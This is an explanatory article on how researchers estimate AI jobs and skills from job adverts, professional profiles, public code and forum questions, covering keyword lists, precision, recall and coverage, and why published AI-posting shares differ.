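# Measuring AI skills and activity from job postings, code repositories, forum questions and other online traces

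## Deciding what counts as AI work and which online traces record it

Online traces are records that people and organisations leave on websites for other purposes and that researchers later use as data. The main traces used to study artificial intelligence (AI) work are job adverts, professional profiles, changes to public code and questions on programming forums. Economists, government departments and international bodies use them to estimate how many people do AI work, where those people are and which skills employers want. They must first decide what to count, and different choices can produce very different totals from the same adverts or profiles.

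### Why official statistics leave a gap

Statistical offices sort jobs by occupation and firms by industry, but AI work spans many of each. Neither the international occupation standard, ISCO-08, nor the current US standard has an AI occupation. In the US system, machine learning engineers usually fall under software developers or data scientists, along with many people who never work with AI. Revisions are also infrequent. ISCO-08, which divides all jobs into 436 groups, dates from 2008. UN Statistics Division (2022) put the usual interval between revisions at 20 years and gave new jobs in information technology as one reason to start the next one. The current US standard dates from 2018, and federal agencies will begin using its successor in 2028, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) page *2028 SOC Revision*.

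Industry codes don't identify AI companies either, at least in the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), commissioned by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, therefore had to find them through their websites, company registers and funding databases. It counted 5,862 firms and about 86,000 AI jobs.

Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, found shortcomings in each of the American surveys and databases that could in principle fill the gap. The monthly survey of job openings samples roughly 16,000 workplaces and has no occupational detail. Payroll records that link workers to employers arrive four to six months late and give the industry but not the occupation. O*NET, the government's database of what each occupation involves, relies on an average of 71 observations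 per occupation, some from as far back as 2006. Dedicated surveys are infrequent. DSIT's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* builds on a predecessor from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

Counting AI workers requires a definition of AI work, however much data is available. The US Department of Defense has personnel files on its whole staff, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that need AI skills. Measures of AI "exposure" do not identify AI workers either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now sorts occupations into four classes by how much of their work AI could do or assist, but a highly exposed occupation may contain nobody who works on AI.

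### Builders or users, stock or flow, demand or supply

An AI builder develops, adapts or maintains AI systems, while an AI user works with AI tools without developing them. In *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, O'Kane gives the examples of a software engineer who builds a machine learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT to help with copyediting. Published definitions differ on whether the writer counts as an AI worker. An OECD working paper, *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, limits the AI workforce to people with the skills to develop and maintain AI systems. This excludes the writer but includes people who have those skills and currently do other work. The US National Science Foundation (NSF 2024), in a report on federal employees, included everyone who has or uses AI knowledge, whatever their job title.

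Some researchers use tiers instead of a yes/no split. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*, from the European think tank interface, has three: people with a user's familiarity, software and data professionals who apply basic AI methods, and the engineers and researchers who develop advanced models. A yes/no count has to put the middle tier on one side or the other. DSIT reports that it has become harder to separate firms that merely adopt AI, which its study leaves out, from firms that build products on top of another company's AI.

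Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, shows how much the definition of AI work affects the count. In the United States in 2025, 2.56% of online job adverts listed some AI skill, but only 0.99% listed one in the machine learning group, which is more closely related to building AI systems. The index's AI skills include ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so an office job that requires either can count towards the 2.56%.

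Whichever group a researcher picks, they must also choose whether to measure a stock or a flow. A stock is how many exist at one moment, such as the machine learning engineers now employed in a city. A flow is how many appear over a period, such as the adverts for engineers posted last year. One can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a city has a steady 1,000 engineers who each stay in a job for four years. Employers must replace about 250 of them a year, and if they advertise every vacancy once, they post about 250 adverts. If engineers start leaving after two years instead, the adverts double to about 500 a year, while the city still has 1,000 engineers.

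Adverts record employers' demand for skills, while profiles record what workers offer. Adverts capture only part of demand, because a firm that already has the engineers it needs posts nothing. The OECD's note on one source of adverts, *Adzuna data*, calls what they measure "residual – and not absolute – demand". O'Kane warns that employers and job-seekers may also add AI skills to adverts and profiles because of hype, and DSIT tightened its criteria because so many business websites had started to mention AI.

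Job adverts usually measure the flow of demand for workers, while online profiles measure the stock of supply, so the two can rank countries differently. By Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, AI skills appeared in 3.0% of adverts in Canada and 1.13% in Germany. Among LinkedIn members, people in AI jobs made up 1.01% in Canada and 1.15% in Germany. Canadian employers may be hiring quickly from a smaller base, or Germans who join LinkedIn may be more technical than Canadians who do. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

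### One engineer's year

In an invented example, a parcel company in Lyon wants software that can read damaged address labels. In January the head of its data team asks former colleagues whether they know anyone suitable, which leaves no public record. On 3 February the company posts an advert for a machine learning engineer on its own website, and a job board copies it. Firms that collect adverts can then store the job title, employer, skills, location and date, but they have to recognise that the two copies are the same advert. The advert also does not mention that the company hopes to hire two people.

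In March the company interviews Ines Duarte and offers her the job, and the advert disappears. It would also have disappeared if the company had given up or had never meant to hire. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which such "ghost" postings made up 18% to 22% of online listings. Ines starts on 1 April, and the payroll system records a new employee at a transport company but nothing about AI.

Ines doesn't update her LinkedIn profile until June. LinkedIn then counts her in its stock of AI talent, but may never count her in its flow of hires. The OECD's note *LinkedIn data* explains that the hiring rate counts members who added a new employer in the same period the job began, so a monthly rate would miss her.

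A programmer keeps nearly all her code in her company's private files, where outsiders can't count it. When she fixes a fault in a free image-processing library on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, the site logs the change with her name and the time. Later she gets stuck and posts a question on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, under the tag for PyTorch, a machine learning toolkit. Someone answers, and she marks the answer as accepted, so the forum now has a public record of the question and an answer that worked. The next time she gets stuck, she asks a chatbot instead, so the forum has no record of her question.

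Ines's colleague Marc does the same work but appears in none of the four sources. He moved from another team without the job being advertised, has no LinkedIn profile and writes only private code. Ines appears in all four, and because the records aren't linked, a researcher who added them up would count her four times.

### The sources and who publishes from them

Job adverts are the most used source. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, gathers them from employers' sites, job boards and government pages. O'Kane says it collects more than 30 million a year in the United States. Lightcast then matches the adverts' varied wording to a standard list of named skills, called a skills taxonomy. According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the company has contributed to the AI Index since 2021. The job site Indeed publishes a series on the share of its adverts that mention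 AI. OECD.AI, the OECD's website for AI policy and data, has built a measure from the job-search site Adzuna. According to *Adzuna data*, it processes around 125,000 vacancies a week from 16 countries, all in IT occupations.

Professional profiles list a person's self-reported jobs, employers, locations and skills. LinkedIn matches the skills to a taxonomy of more than 41,000 and sorts the AI skills into "AI engineering" (deep learning, computer vision) and "AI literacy" (ChatGPT, prompt engineering), which roughly separates people who build AI from people who use it. LinkedIn computes the figures that OECD.AI and the AI Index publish. The OECD.AI sample normally includes a country only if its LinkedIn members number at least 40% of its labour force, though *LinkedIn data* makes an exception for India because of its economic weight.

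Public code is stored in repositories, project folders that keep every past version of each file. Each logged change, or commit, has an author and a time. Every quarter, GitHub gives OECD.AI a list of public repositories whose topic labels or content mark them as AI-related, and OECD.AI counts their commits by country. The OECD's note *GitHub data* reports that in 2025 OECD.AI could place only 33.1% of those contributions in any country. Stanford HAI puts the number of AI projects on GitHub at 5.6 million, and GitHub publishes general statistics on developer activity by country. A commit records work that someone did, paid or unpaid, rather than demand or supply.

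Forum questions record problems people had while programming. OECD.AI selects questions from Stack Overflow using more than 60 topic tags and counts questions, answers and accepted answers separately, according to its note *Stack Overflow*. It also tracks which countries the questions and the answers come from. Students and hobbyists ask questions too, so these data measure activity and interest more than employment.

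### Precision, recall and coverage

Each of these sources needs a rule for deciding which items concern AI. For job adverts, the rule is often a keyword list, a set of terms whose presence marks an advert as AI-related. The list by Alekseeva and colleagues is a well-known example. An AI posting is any online job advert that the stated rule classes as asking for AI skills, even if that classification is wrong.

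Three quantities describe how far the resulting count can stray. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are AI-related. Recall is the share of the truly AI-related items that the rule flags. Coverage is the share of the real activity that leaves any record in the source. Suppose that in one month employers in a region set out to fill 100 AI jobs. They advertise 60 online and fill the other 40 through referrals or internal moves. The region's job sites carry 1,000 adverts in all, one for each job, and a keyword list sorts them like this:

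| | Really an AI job | Not an AI job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is 45/50, or 90%. Recall is 45/60, or 75%. Coverage is 60/100, or 60%. The raw count of 50 is half the true number of jobs, and anyone who knew all three rates could recover the truth:

true number = flagged × precision ÷ (recall × coverage) = 50 × 0.90 ÷ (0.75 × 0.60) = 100

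A count can also be right by accident. If the list had flagged 60 adverts, including the same 45 correct ones, its total would have matched the 60 real AI adverts because the 15 it wrongly included would have offset the 15 it missed. These errors matter little for a regional total, but they make any claim about which firms are hiring much less reliable.

Some of the three rates are harder to estimate than others. To estimate precision, a researcher reads a sample of the flagged adverts. Estimating recall requires searching the unflagged adverts, where only 15 in 950 in this example are the ones wanted, so a sample of 100 would turn up one or two. Estimating coverage requires an outside benchmark, because the missing jobs do not appear in the collected adverts. Coverage also differs between groups. O’Kane notes that shops may rely on help-wanted signs, and that academics, who do a good deal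 of AI development, are less likely than sales workers to keep an online profile.

Precision and recall also depend on the earlier choice between counting builders and counting users. An advert for a copywriter who knows ChatGPT is a correct hit in a count of users but an error in a count of builders. The Dutch statistics office, CBS, ran into this problem with company websites. Its *AI-producing companies* explains that an earlier CBS study defined AI companies too broadly when choosing training examples, which was partly why the models could not reliably tell AI companies from others. Its next attempt targeted only companies that produce AI systems.

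## Building a keyword list to find AI jobs in online postings

Data companies collect job adverts, remove duplicates and match the wording of each advert to a skills taxonomy. Researchers usually buy the adverts with the skills already extracted, so they control only the list of AI keywords and the number of keywords an advert must contain to count as an AI posting. These choices can change the estimated share of AI postings several-fold. With one OECD keyword list, 0.5% of American adverts from 2018 count as AI postings if two keywords are required, and 2.5% if one is enough.

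### From job advert to AI posting

Much of the research uses adverts from Burning Glass Technologies, now part of Lightcast. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) reports that Burning Glass gathered them from roughly 40,000 company websites and job boards, with no more than 5% from any one source, and used an algorithm to remove duplicates. This step should reduce the two copies of the Lyon parcel company's advert to one record. Any remaining duplicates do the most harm if they are more common among AI jobs than other jobs, because they then raise the AI share as well as the total number of adverts.

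Software then converts each advert's wording to the taxonomy's standard names, so "ability to work as a team" becomes "team work". If the Lyon advert asked for someone who had "trained convolutional nets in PyTorch", the software should record two skills, convolutional neural networks and PyTorch. *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, an OECD working paper (Squicciarini and Nachtigall, 2021), used a Burning Glass taxonomy of more than 17,000 skills.

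A researcher without a taxonomy can search the text directly, but O'Kane warns that this tends to produce false positives and takes a lot of checking. For example, a simple search for "torch", the name of an older machine learning tool, would also find adverts for welders.

Taxonomies have faults too, such as recording one skill under several names. Squicciarini and Nachtigall found the same tool recorded as "Torch" in some adverts and "Torch (Machine Learning)" in others. In the data for Singapore, "Weka (machine learning)" always appeared with plain "WEKA", so a single requirement looked like two skills. This is harmless if one skill is enough to make an advert an AI posting, but if two are required, an advert could qualify by naming one tool. Squicciarini and Nachtigall merged such variants, spelled out abbreviations and stripped punctuation, but made exceptions by hand for cases like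 C and C++, which are different programming languages. They also treated "Supervised Learning (Machine Learning)" as one skill, because they assumed Burning Glass had added the words in brackets only to explain the term.

Once the rule has picked out the AI postings, most researchers divide their number by the total number of postings. Data companies add new websites over time, so the number of AI postings can rise simply because the company is collecting more postings overall. In Squicciarini and Nachtigall's Canadian data, AI postings grew by 80% between 2012 and 2014, from 475 to 855. Total postings grew faster, from 487,251 to 1,286,119, so the AI share fell by about a third, from 0.097% to 0.066%.

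### What Alekseeva and colleagues found

In *The demand for AI skills in the labor market*, Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues (2021) used Burning Glass data to track American employers' demand for AI specialists from 2010 to 2019. They identified this demand from the skills listed in job adverts, so they could look for it in every occupation instead of only in a few technical job titles. Demand rose steeply in most industries and occupations. It was highest in IT occupations, followed by architecture and engineering, then scientific and management occupations. In an earlier version of the paper, Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues (2020) reported that demand was highest in the information, professional services and finance sectors.

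Researchers using other keyword lists found much the same pattern. Squicciarini and Nachtigall found that these three sectors were also the most AI-intensive in Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Acemoglu and colleagues found the sharpest growth in the same three sectors and in manufacturing. The choice of keywords seems to affect the number of AI jobs found more than the sectors in which they are concentrated.

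Alekseeva and colleagues also found that adverts asking for AI skills offered 11% more pay than other adverts from the same firm, and 5% more than other adverts with the same job title. Part of the 11% therefore seems to arise because firms ask for AI skills in jobs that would pay well anyway. The premium was largest in management occupations.

Comparing adverts within a firm also helps separate the value of AI skills from differences in how much employers pay. Firms that asked for AI skills more often also offered higher salaries in their non-AI jobs, so a simple comparison of AI and non-AI adverts across the whole economy would mix the two effects. These firms also tended to have a higher stock market value, more cash and more spending on research and development.

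Errors in the keyword list affect pay estimates too. If half the flagged adverts were false matches with ordinary pay, a true pay premium of 11% for AI jobs would appear as 5.5%. If the false matches were well-paid programming jobs, the estimate could be too high instead.

More recent estimates of the premium are much larger, but they rest on different comparisons. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) puts the American premium at almost 30% by the end of 2025, after controlling for industry, education, experience, state and time. It does not control for employer or job title, so the gap between 11% and 30% does not measure how much the premium has grown. The premium in *Pay and Beyond* does rise clearly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which is better evidence of growth. Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* gives a similar figure of 28%, or nearly $18,000 a year, based on more than 1.3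 billion adverts.

### Choosing the terms

Acemoglu and colleagues published the full list behind their main measure. It has 33 entries, which include:

- techniques, such as neural networks, random forests and unsupervised learning
- tasks that AI systems perform, such as speech recognition, machine translation and sentiment analysis
- tools, such as Keras, OpenCV and XGBoost.

An advert counts as an AI job if it asks for at least one term on the list. The list omits Python, a general programming language that many AI developers use, and the bare term "artificial intelligence", which employers can add to an advert without having any particular work in mind.

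Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a broad measure. Burning Glass groups related skills into clusters, and this measure includes every skill in the clusters for machine learning, AI, natural language processing and data science. This avoids choosing terms one by one, but they were concerned that it would bring in IT work unrelated to core AI. They used the short list for their main results and the broad measure as a check. Because they were studying businesses that use AI, they also dropped the information sector and professional and business services, which include many of the firms that sell it.

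For their OECD paper, Squicciarini and Nachtigall took most of their keywords from earlier OECD work by Baruffaldi and colleagues on AI in science and technology. Specialists at a British government department supplied the names of software. The result has four types of keyword:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Generic terms | artificial intelligence, machine learning |
| Approaches | decision trees, deep learning, neural network |
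| Applications | computer vision, robotics, text mining |
| Software and libraries | Keras, Spark, TensorFlow |

Some terms on Squicciarini and Nachtigall's list are weaker evidence of AI work than others. Robotics can involve AI, but many robots repeat fixed movements. Statisticians used decision trees and Bayesian methods long before most employers advertised for AI skills. Python is also on the list, and their later test showed that it caused the most trouble. They left out linear and logistic regression, standard statistical methods that machine learning engineers also use, and did not count data science as an AI skill. The list therefore misses some real AI jobs, which they accepted because they wanted a cautious, lower-bound estimate.

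Leaving the same skills out of a keyword list can affect results very differently from country to country. Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues studied adverts from 2019 to 2022 in *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (2023). In a column about the results for the economics website VoxEU, they report that about 5% of AI postings across the countries asked for autonomous driving skills, compared with 19% in France and 17% in Sweden. A list without those skills could miss up to a fifth of French AI postings while barely changing the average.

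Some researchers use a data company's ready-made category instead of writing their own list. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) counts a job as an AI role if the advert has at least one skill from Lightcast's "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" subcategory. *Skills or Degree?* (2023) takes its AI skills from the same subcategory and lists them. Most are relevant, such as PyTorch, transfer learning and semi-supervised learning. "Amazon Alexa" is less clear, and "Programmatic Media Buying" is the automated purchase of advertising space, so a rule that requires only one skill would count an advert for an online ad buyer with that skill as an AI posting.

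The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, split AI-related jobs into core and adjacent positions. Its *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent Part II* used predefined categories in the Burning Glass data. The split avoids drawing a single line between AI and related fields, but the two groups overlap. In the first part, *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent*, data science is in both, so an advert tagged as data science is counted twice if the groups are added together. If a region had 60 core adverts and 100 adjacent ones, and 30 data science adverts were in both groups, the region would have 130 AI-related adverts, not 160.

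Lightcast's own list is far longer than that of Acemoglu and colleagues, and a posting counts as an AI job if it asks for just one skill on it. Lightcast's economists and researchers compiled the list with industry experts, originally for the AI Index. Its stated length varies, from over 300 skills in *How Can We Understand AI?* to over 350 in nine clusters in Magrini (2025), *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, and more than 400 in ten clusters in Magrini (2026), *Emerging skills in AI jobs*. For the 2026 AI Index, Lightcast added 24 skills and a cluster for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that the definition also covers AI ethics and governance. A posting for a lawyer to write a company's AI policy could therefore count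 as an AI job.

Indeed's measure is broader still because it includes any mention of AI, not only AI skills. The AI Tracker, run by the job site's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, counts any advert containing "artificial intelligence" or one of a set of related keywords. The advert might be for a job training models, or it might only describe the employer as an AI company. Ontario now requires many employers to disclose in their adverts if they use AI to screen applicants, so the term can appear in an advert for any kind of job.

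Indeed Hiring Lab searched several hundred thousand adverts for nearly 600 keywords. It examined the words around each match to separate adverts for people who would build AI from "shallow" mentions with no clear use for it. Employers used general terms such as "AI" and "GenAI" far more often than narrower ones such as "LLM" (large language model) and "NLP" (natural language processing). An index built on the general terms is useful for tracking how often employers mention AI, but it will overstate demand for people who can develop it.

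Researchers can also build a keyword list from the job adverts themselves. *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (2026) does this by using language models to find and organise the terms.

### How many terms an advert must contain

A long list with weak terms can still work if an advert must contain more than one keyword to count. Squicciarini and Nachtigall required two keywords from different groups of related ideas, and at most one of the two could be software. Python with machine learning meets this rule. An advert with only "fuzzy c" and "fuzzy logic" fails because both terms belong to the same group, and one with only Python and Keras fails because both are software. Python with data science also fails because data science is not on the list, and Squicciarini and Nachtigall assume that such an advert is for a data science job.

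To see how much this rule mattered, they recounted the adverts with one keyword instead of two:

| | 2012, two keywords | 2012, one keyword | Increase | 2018, two keywords | 2018, one keyword | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 475 | 6,425 | 14-fold | 3,844 | 19,996 | 5-fold |
| Singapore | 251 | 2,686 | 11-fold | 4,888 | 15,537 | 3-fold |
| United Kingdom | 3,647 | 50,943 | 14-fold | 27,704 | 137,273 | 5-fold |
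| United States | 19,462 | 211,508 | 11-fold | 149,809 | 731,009 | 5-fold |

In 2012 the looser rule multiplied the number of AI postings by more than ten in every country. By 2018 it multiplied them by only three to five, but that still added about 581,000 postings in the United States alone. Python accounted for more of the extra postings than any other keyword in every year. "Cluster analysis", a method of sorting data into groups, also accounted for many in the early years, but its share had fallen below 5% by 2017.

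Removing Python from the list could exclude relevant postings. *The human capital behind AI*, another OECD paper, found that skills related to Python and to machine learning were "must-haves" in British and American AI postings. An advert whose only keywords are Python and computer vision is probably for an AI developer, but it would have just one keyword if Python were removed. The two-keyword rule allows Python to stay on the list because it counts Python only when another keyword also appears.

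Squicciarini and Nachtigall also found that requiring three keywords instead of two would have halved the number of AI postings in 2018. For the United States, half of the original AI total is about 75,000 adverts, or 0.26% of all those posted that year. With the same keyword list, the estimated US share is therefore roughly 2.5% if a posting must contain one keyword, 0.5% if it must contain two, and 0.3% if it must contain three.

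The test shows how sensitive the count is, but not which count is closest to the truth. Squicciarini and Nachtigall describe the result of the one-keyword rule as an "overestimation", which is plausible given how prominent Python is. But some of the 581,000 extra American adverts surely named only one technique and were still for people who build AI. Someone would have to read a sample of the adverts to find out how many.

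The rule also affects the apparent rate of growth. As a share of all American adverts each year, the table's two-keyword count rose almost fourfold, from 0.14% in 2012 to 0.51% in 2018, while the one-keyword count rose 1.7-fold, from 1.48% to 2.51%.

Changes in how employers write adverts may explain part of the difference. In 2012, no AI posting in Canada or Singapore listed more than seven AI skills, and none in the United Kingdom or United States listed more than nine. By 2015, all four countries had adverts that listed ten or more. As adverts list more AI skills, a larger share of them will pass a two-keyword rule. Suppose a city posts 100 AI jobs every year. If 20 of the adverts contain two keywords in the first year and 60 do a few years later, the two-keyword count triples although demand hasn't changed. A one-keyword rule is less affected by this, but more affected by the spread of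 Python into other work.

In 2018, Singapore had the highest share under both the one-keyword and two-keyword rules, followed by the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The size of the gaps depended on the rule. Singapore's share was 1.9 times the American share under the two-keyword rule, but only 1.2 times under the one-keyword rule.

Borgonovi and colleagues dealt with weak terms differently, by dividing AI skills into generic and specific ones. According to the VoxEU column, they counted an advert if it had at least one specific skill or at least two generic ones. O'Kane, a co-author of the study, says the distinction protects against employers adding AI terms because of hype. Her summary gives a stricter rule, that an advert must always have at least one specific skill. An advert with two generic skills and no specific one would therefore count under the column's rule but not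 under the one in O'Kane's summary.

### Four adverts and three rules

An ordinary advert for a machine learning engineer names several AI skills and passes every rule. The rules disagree most about less typical adverts, such as the four invented ones below. Suppose the keyword list has only four terms, each in its own group: Python, machine learning, computer vision and speech recognition. Python is the only software term. Python and machine learning are generic, and the other two are specific.

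- A travel agency wants a web developer who knows Python to maintain its booking site.
- A camera maker wants an engineer to develop computer vision systems in C++.
- A software company wants a salesperson to sell its machine learning and speech recognition products to hospitals.
- A parcel company wants an analyst to build models that predict late deliveries, using logistic regression.

The aim is to count people who build AI, and the engineer clearly qualifies. The analyst is a less certain case, but counts here because this example treats a model that learns from past deliveries as AI.

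| Advert | One keyword | Two keywords | Two generic or one specific | Really an AI builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Computer vision engineer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salesperson | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery analyst | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI postings | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The one-keyword rule flags the engineer's advert but also the web developer's, because that one mentions Python. The two-keyword rule excludes the web developer's advert but misses the engineer's, which names only one skill on the list. The only advert it flags, the salesperson's, is a false positive. The rule that distinguishes generic from specific skills classifies both the web developer's and the engineer's adverts correctly.

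None of the three handles the other two adverts. The salesperson's advert has strong AI terms, but they describe the products, not the work. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, since a longer description of the products would contain more keywords. The analyst's advert has no terms from the list. Adding "logistic regression" to the list would catch it, but would also catch adverts for medical statisticians and credit-risk analysts who do not think of their work as AI.

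The third rule's total of two is right only because wrongly including the salesperson offsets missing the analyst.

The rule based on generic and specific skills is the best of these three for counting AI builders, provided the skills are labelled sensibly. Counting AI users would require a different list and a different rule. The list should include ChatGPT and other everyday tools, and one mention should usually be enough, because a posting for an office job is unlikely to mention two of them.

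### How published shares differ

Published estimates of the AI share of job postings range from under 0.2% to about 10%. Much of that range comes from differences in the keyword lists and rules used, though country and year also matter.

At the low end, Borgonovi and colleagues found that AI postings were less than 1% of all postings in each of the 14 countries they studied, in every year from 2019 to 2022. The United States had the highest share in 2022, at 0.84%. The United Kingdom and Canada had about 0.5%, and New Zealand and Belgium had less than 0.2%. The share rose by 33% on average over the period. It did not change in Sweden and Austria, and it rose by 150% in New Zealand, where it started at less than 0.1%.

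*AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study by the British government's DSIT, counted 448,484 AI postings between January 2021 and December 2023, or 1.7% of all British adverts. That share is more than three times the OECD figure for 2022, although both studies used Lightcast data. Timing is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because 2022 falls in the middle of DSIT's period. A broader definition of AI skills is a more likely explanation.

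The American estimates show a similar spread:

| Period | Share of adverts | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.51% | Two keywords from different groups | Squicciarini and Nachtigall |
| 2018 | 2.51% | One keyword from the same list | Squicciarini and Nachtigall |
| 2022 | 0.84% | Two generic skills or one specific skill | VoxEU |
| 2025 | 2.56% | One skill from Lightcast's list | Stanford HAI |
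| End of 2025 | 4.2% | Any mention of AI or a related keyword | Indeed Hiring Lab |

*By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, used Lightcast data and a one-skill rule to estimate that AI jobs made up about 0.5% of American postings in 2010 and 1.7% in 2024. *Pay and Beyond* puts the share at between 1% and 1.5% before late 2022 and nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025. That last figure describes the end of the year, while the AI Index's lower figure of 2.56% covers the whole year. This difference alone can create a sizeable gap when the share is growing fast.

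The newest AI Index figures point to unusually fast growth. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* puts the AI share of American job adverts at about 2.5% in 2025, up 55% in a year. That implies about 1.6% in 2024, close to the 1.7% found by Galeano and colleagues. Lightcast revises its list every year, so some of the increase could come from added skills if it did not recount the 2024 adverts with the new list. Singapore had the highest share of any country in the 2026 index, at 4.7%.

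Indeed's figures are higher still. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job seeker searches for AI roles have grown* (2026) reports that nearly 5% of adverts on the site mentioned AI or a related skill at the end of February 2026. In Ireland the share was about one in ten, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. It attributed Ireland's lead over the United States, Britain, France and Germany to the size of the Irish technology sector. Large shares of Irish adverts in human resources, sales, and arts and entertainment also mentioned AI. Many of those jobs probably involve using AI tools or working for a company that promotes them, so they would not count in a study of people who build AI.

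The same share can also reflect quite different mixes of jobs at different times. Until early 2022, growth in Indeed's tracker came mainly from the machine learning and modelling skills that data scientists need. Hiring for data science roles then declined, and the tracker fell with it. It began to rise again in mid-2023 as employers asked for newer skills related to generative AI.

Comparing shares across studies can therefore suggest very different trends. American demand for AI skills appears to have barely grown between 2018 and 2025 if the AI Index figure for 2025 is compared with the one-keyword figure for 2018, and to have grown fivefold if it is compared with the two-keyword figure. Neither comparison is valid, because the 2018 list includes Python and the 2025 figure uses a different list. The long series from Galeano and colleagues is a better guide, because it uses the same source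 of adverts and the same one-skill rule at both ends of its period.

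## Testing a keyword list and keeping it accurate

Published counts of AI job postings differ several-fold. The most direct way to find out which is closest to the truth is to label a sample of postings by hand, use it to estimate the keyword list's precision and recall, and correct the count. The correction soon goes out of date because employers keep changing how they write about AI.

### Labelling a sample

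Before reading any adverts, the researcher writes down what should count and how to treat borderline cases, such as a salesperson who sells machine learning products. Two people then label the same adverts separately, without knowing which ones the list flagged. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague, and the researcher needs to fix it before testing the list.

Suppose a region's employers posted a million adverts last year and a keyword list flags 10,000 of them. The readers check 400 flagged adverts at random and find that 320 are for real AI jobs. Precision is 320/400, or 0.8, so about 8,000 of the 10,000 flagged adverts are for real AI jobs. The margin of error for a sample of 400 is about four percentage points, so the true number is probably between 7,600 and 8,400.

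If recall is 0.6, those 8,000 adverts are 60% of all the AI adverts in the region:

corrected count = flagged × precision ÷ recall = 10,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 13,300

The list wrongly included 2,000 adverts and missed about 5,300, so the raw count was a quarter too low. The formula leaves out coverage because it estimates the number of AI adverts, not AI jobs.

Recall is the hard part to measure because the 5,300 missed adverts are scattered among 990,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged adverts would contain about five of them. Reviewers who find five can conclude only that the list probably missed between 1,600 and 11,500 adverts, so the corrected count could be anywhere from 9,600 to 19,500.

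They can get a more precise count by searching where missed adverts are most likely to be. Suppose 90,000 of the unflagged adverts are for jobs in IT, engineering and data analysis. The readers label 1,000 of these and find 59 AI jobs, which implies about 5,300 in the whole group. They also label 1,000 of the other 900,000 and find none. The rate in that group could still be as high as 0.3%, or 2,700 adverts, but the corrected count now probably lies between 12,000 and 17,500. At a minute per advert, one person could read all 2,400 in 40 hours.

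Correcting every count by the same precision works for the total but can mislead in comparisons between occupations. In its study of American adverts from July 2024 to June 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab found that 95% of the AI mentions in food preparation adverts concerned tools for recruiting staff. In marketing and management, more than 60% of the adverts that mentioned AI were about developing or using it. Applying the same precision to both groups would overstate the number of AI jobs in food preparation, so each group in a comparison needs its own sample for estimating precision.

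### Why a sound list decays

A list loses recall when employers adopt terms that are not on it, and loses precision when its terms spread to other kinds of job. Falling precision can look like growth. Suppose a list flags 10,000 adverts with a precision of 0.8, and three years later flags 16,000 with a precision of 0.5. It correctly flags 8,000 adverts in both years, but a researcher who reused the old precision would report 12,800 in the later year, an increase of 60%.

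The easiest problem to spot in a keyword list is that it lacks newer terms. A list finished before November 2022 could not include ChatGPT. To track newer terms separately, Indeed Hiring Lab searched Canadian adverts for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language models". Only 0.28% of adverts contained one in late January 2025, and 58% of those were in technology, mathematics and science, fields that accounted for 6% of all adverts. Many of the adverts with newer terms probably also named an older skill such as machine learning, so an old list would still have found them. An old list will miss more such adverts as employers stop including the older terms.

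Employers may also stop naming AI. Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning says it examined about 15.3 million postings from Singapore and the United States between 2020 and 2025, concentrating on selected roles in finance and manufacturing. Its *Navigating AI Driven Skill Change* reports that explicit mentions of AI skills declined after generative AI arrived, and suggests that AI is becoming part of ordinary tools and workflows. If an accountant will use AI inside a standard accounting program, the advert may name only the program, and no new keyword could recover it. The decline may not extend beyond the roles in the study, since broader measures of AI mentions have risen.

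Counts that once consisted mostly of people who build AI now also include people who use it. Indeed Hiring Lab counted the standardised job titles for which at least five adverts in a quarter had "AI" or a close equivalent in the employer's own title. There were 264 in the United States in early 2022, 159 a year later and 822 in early 2026. By then, 63% of these titles were outside technology, and one advert was for a physical therapist who would use AI for documentation.

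Searching only titles avoids much of the noise in the rest of an advert, because an employer who puts AI in the title probably considers it central to the job. Some titles still mention AI for other reasons. For example, one American advert was titled "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", which describes a perk. A title search also misses data scientists and software engineers who build AI but whose job titles don't mention it. Indeed Hiring Lab left out Italy because "ai" is a common Italian word meaning "to the" or "at the".

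Company boilerplate, the standard text a firm pastes into every advert, causes further errors. Among US adverts that mentioned AI, Indeed Hiring Lab put 52% in a category for developing or directly using AI and 13.6% in one for recruiting tools. About a quarter had no clear theme, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company". The 52% includes adverts for people who only write prompts, so a rule that counted every advert mentioning AI as a job building AI would have a precision below 52%.

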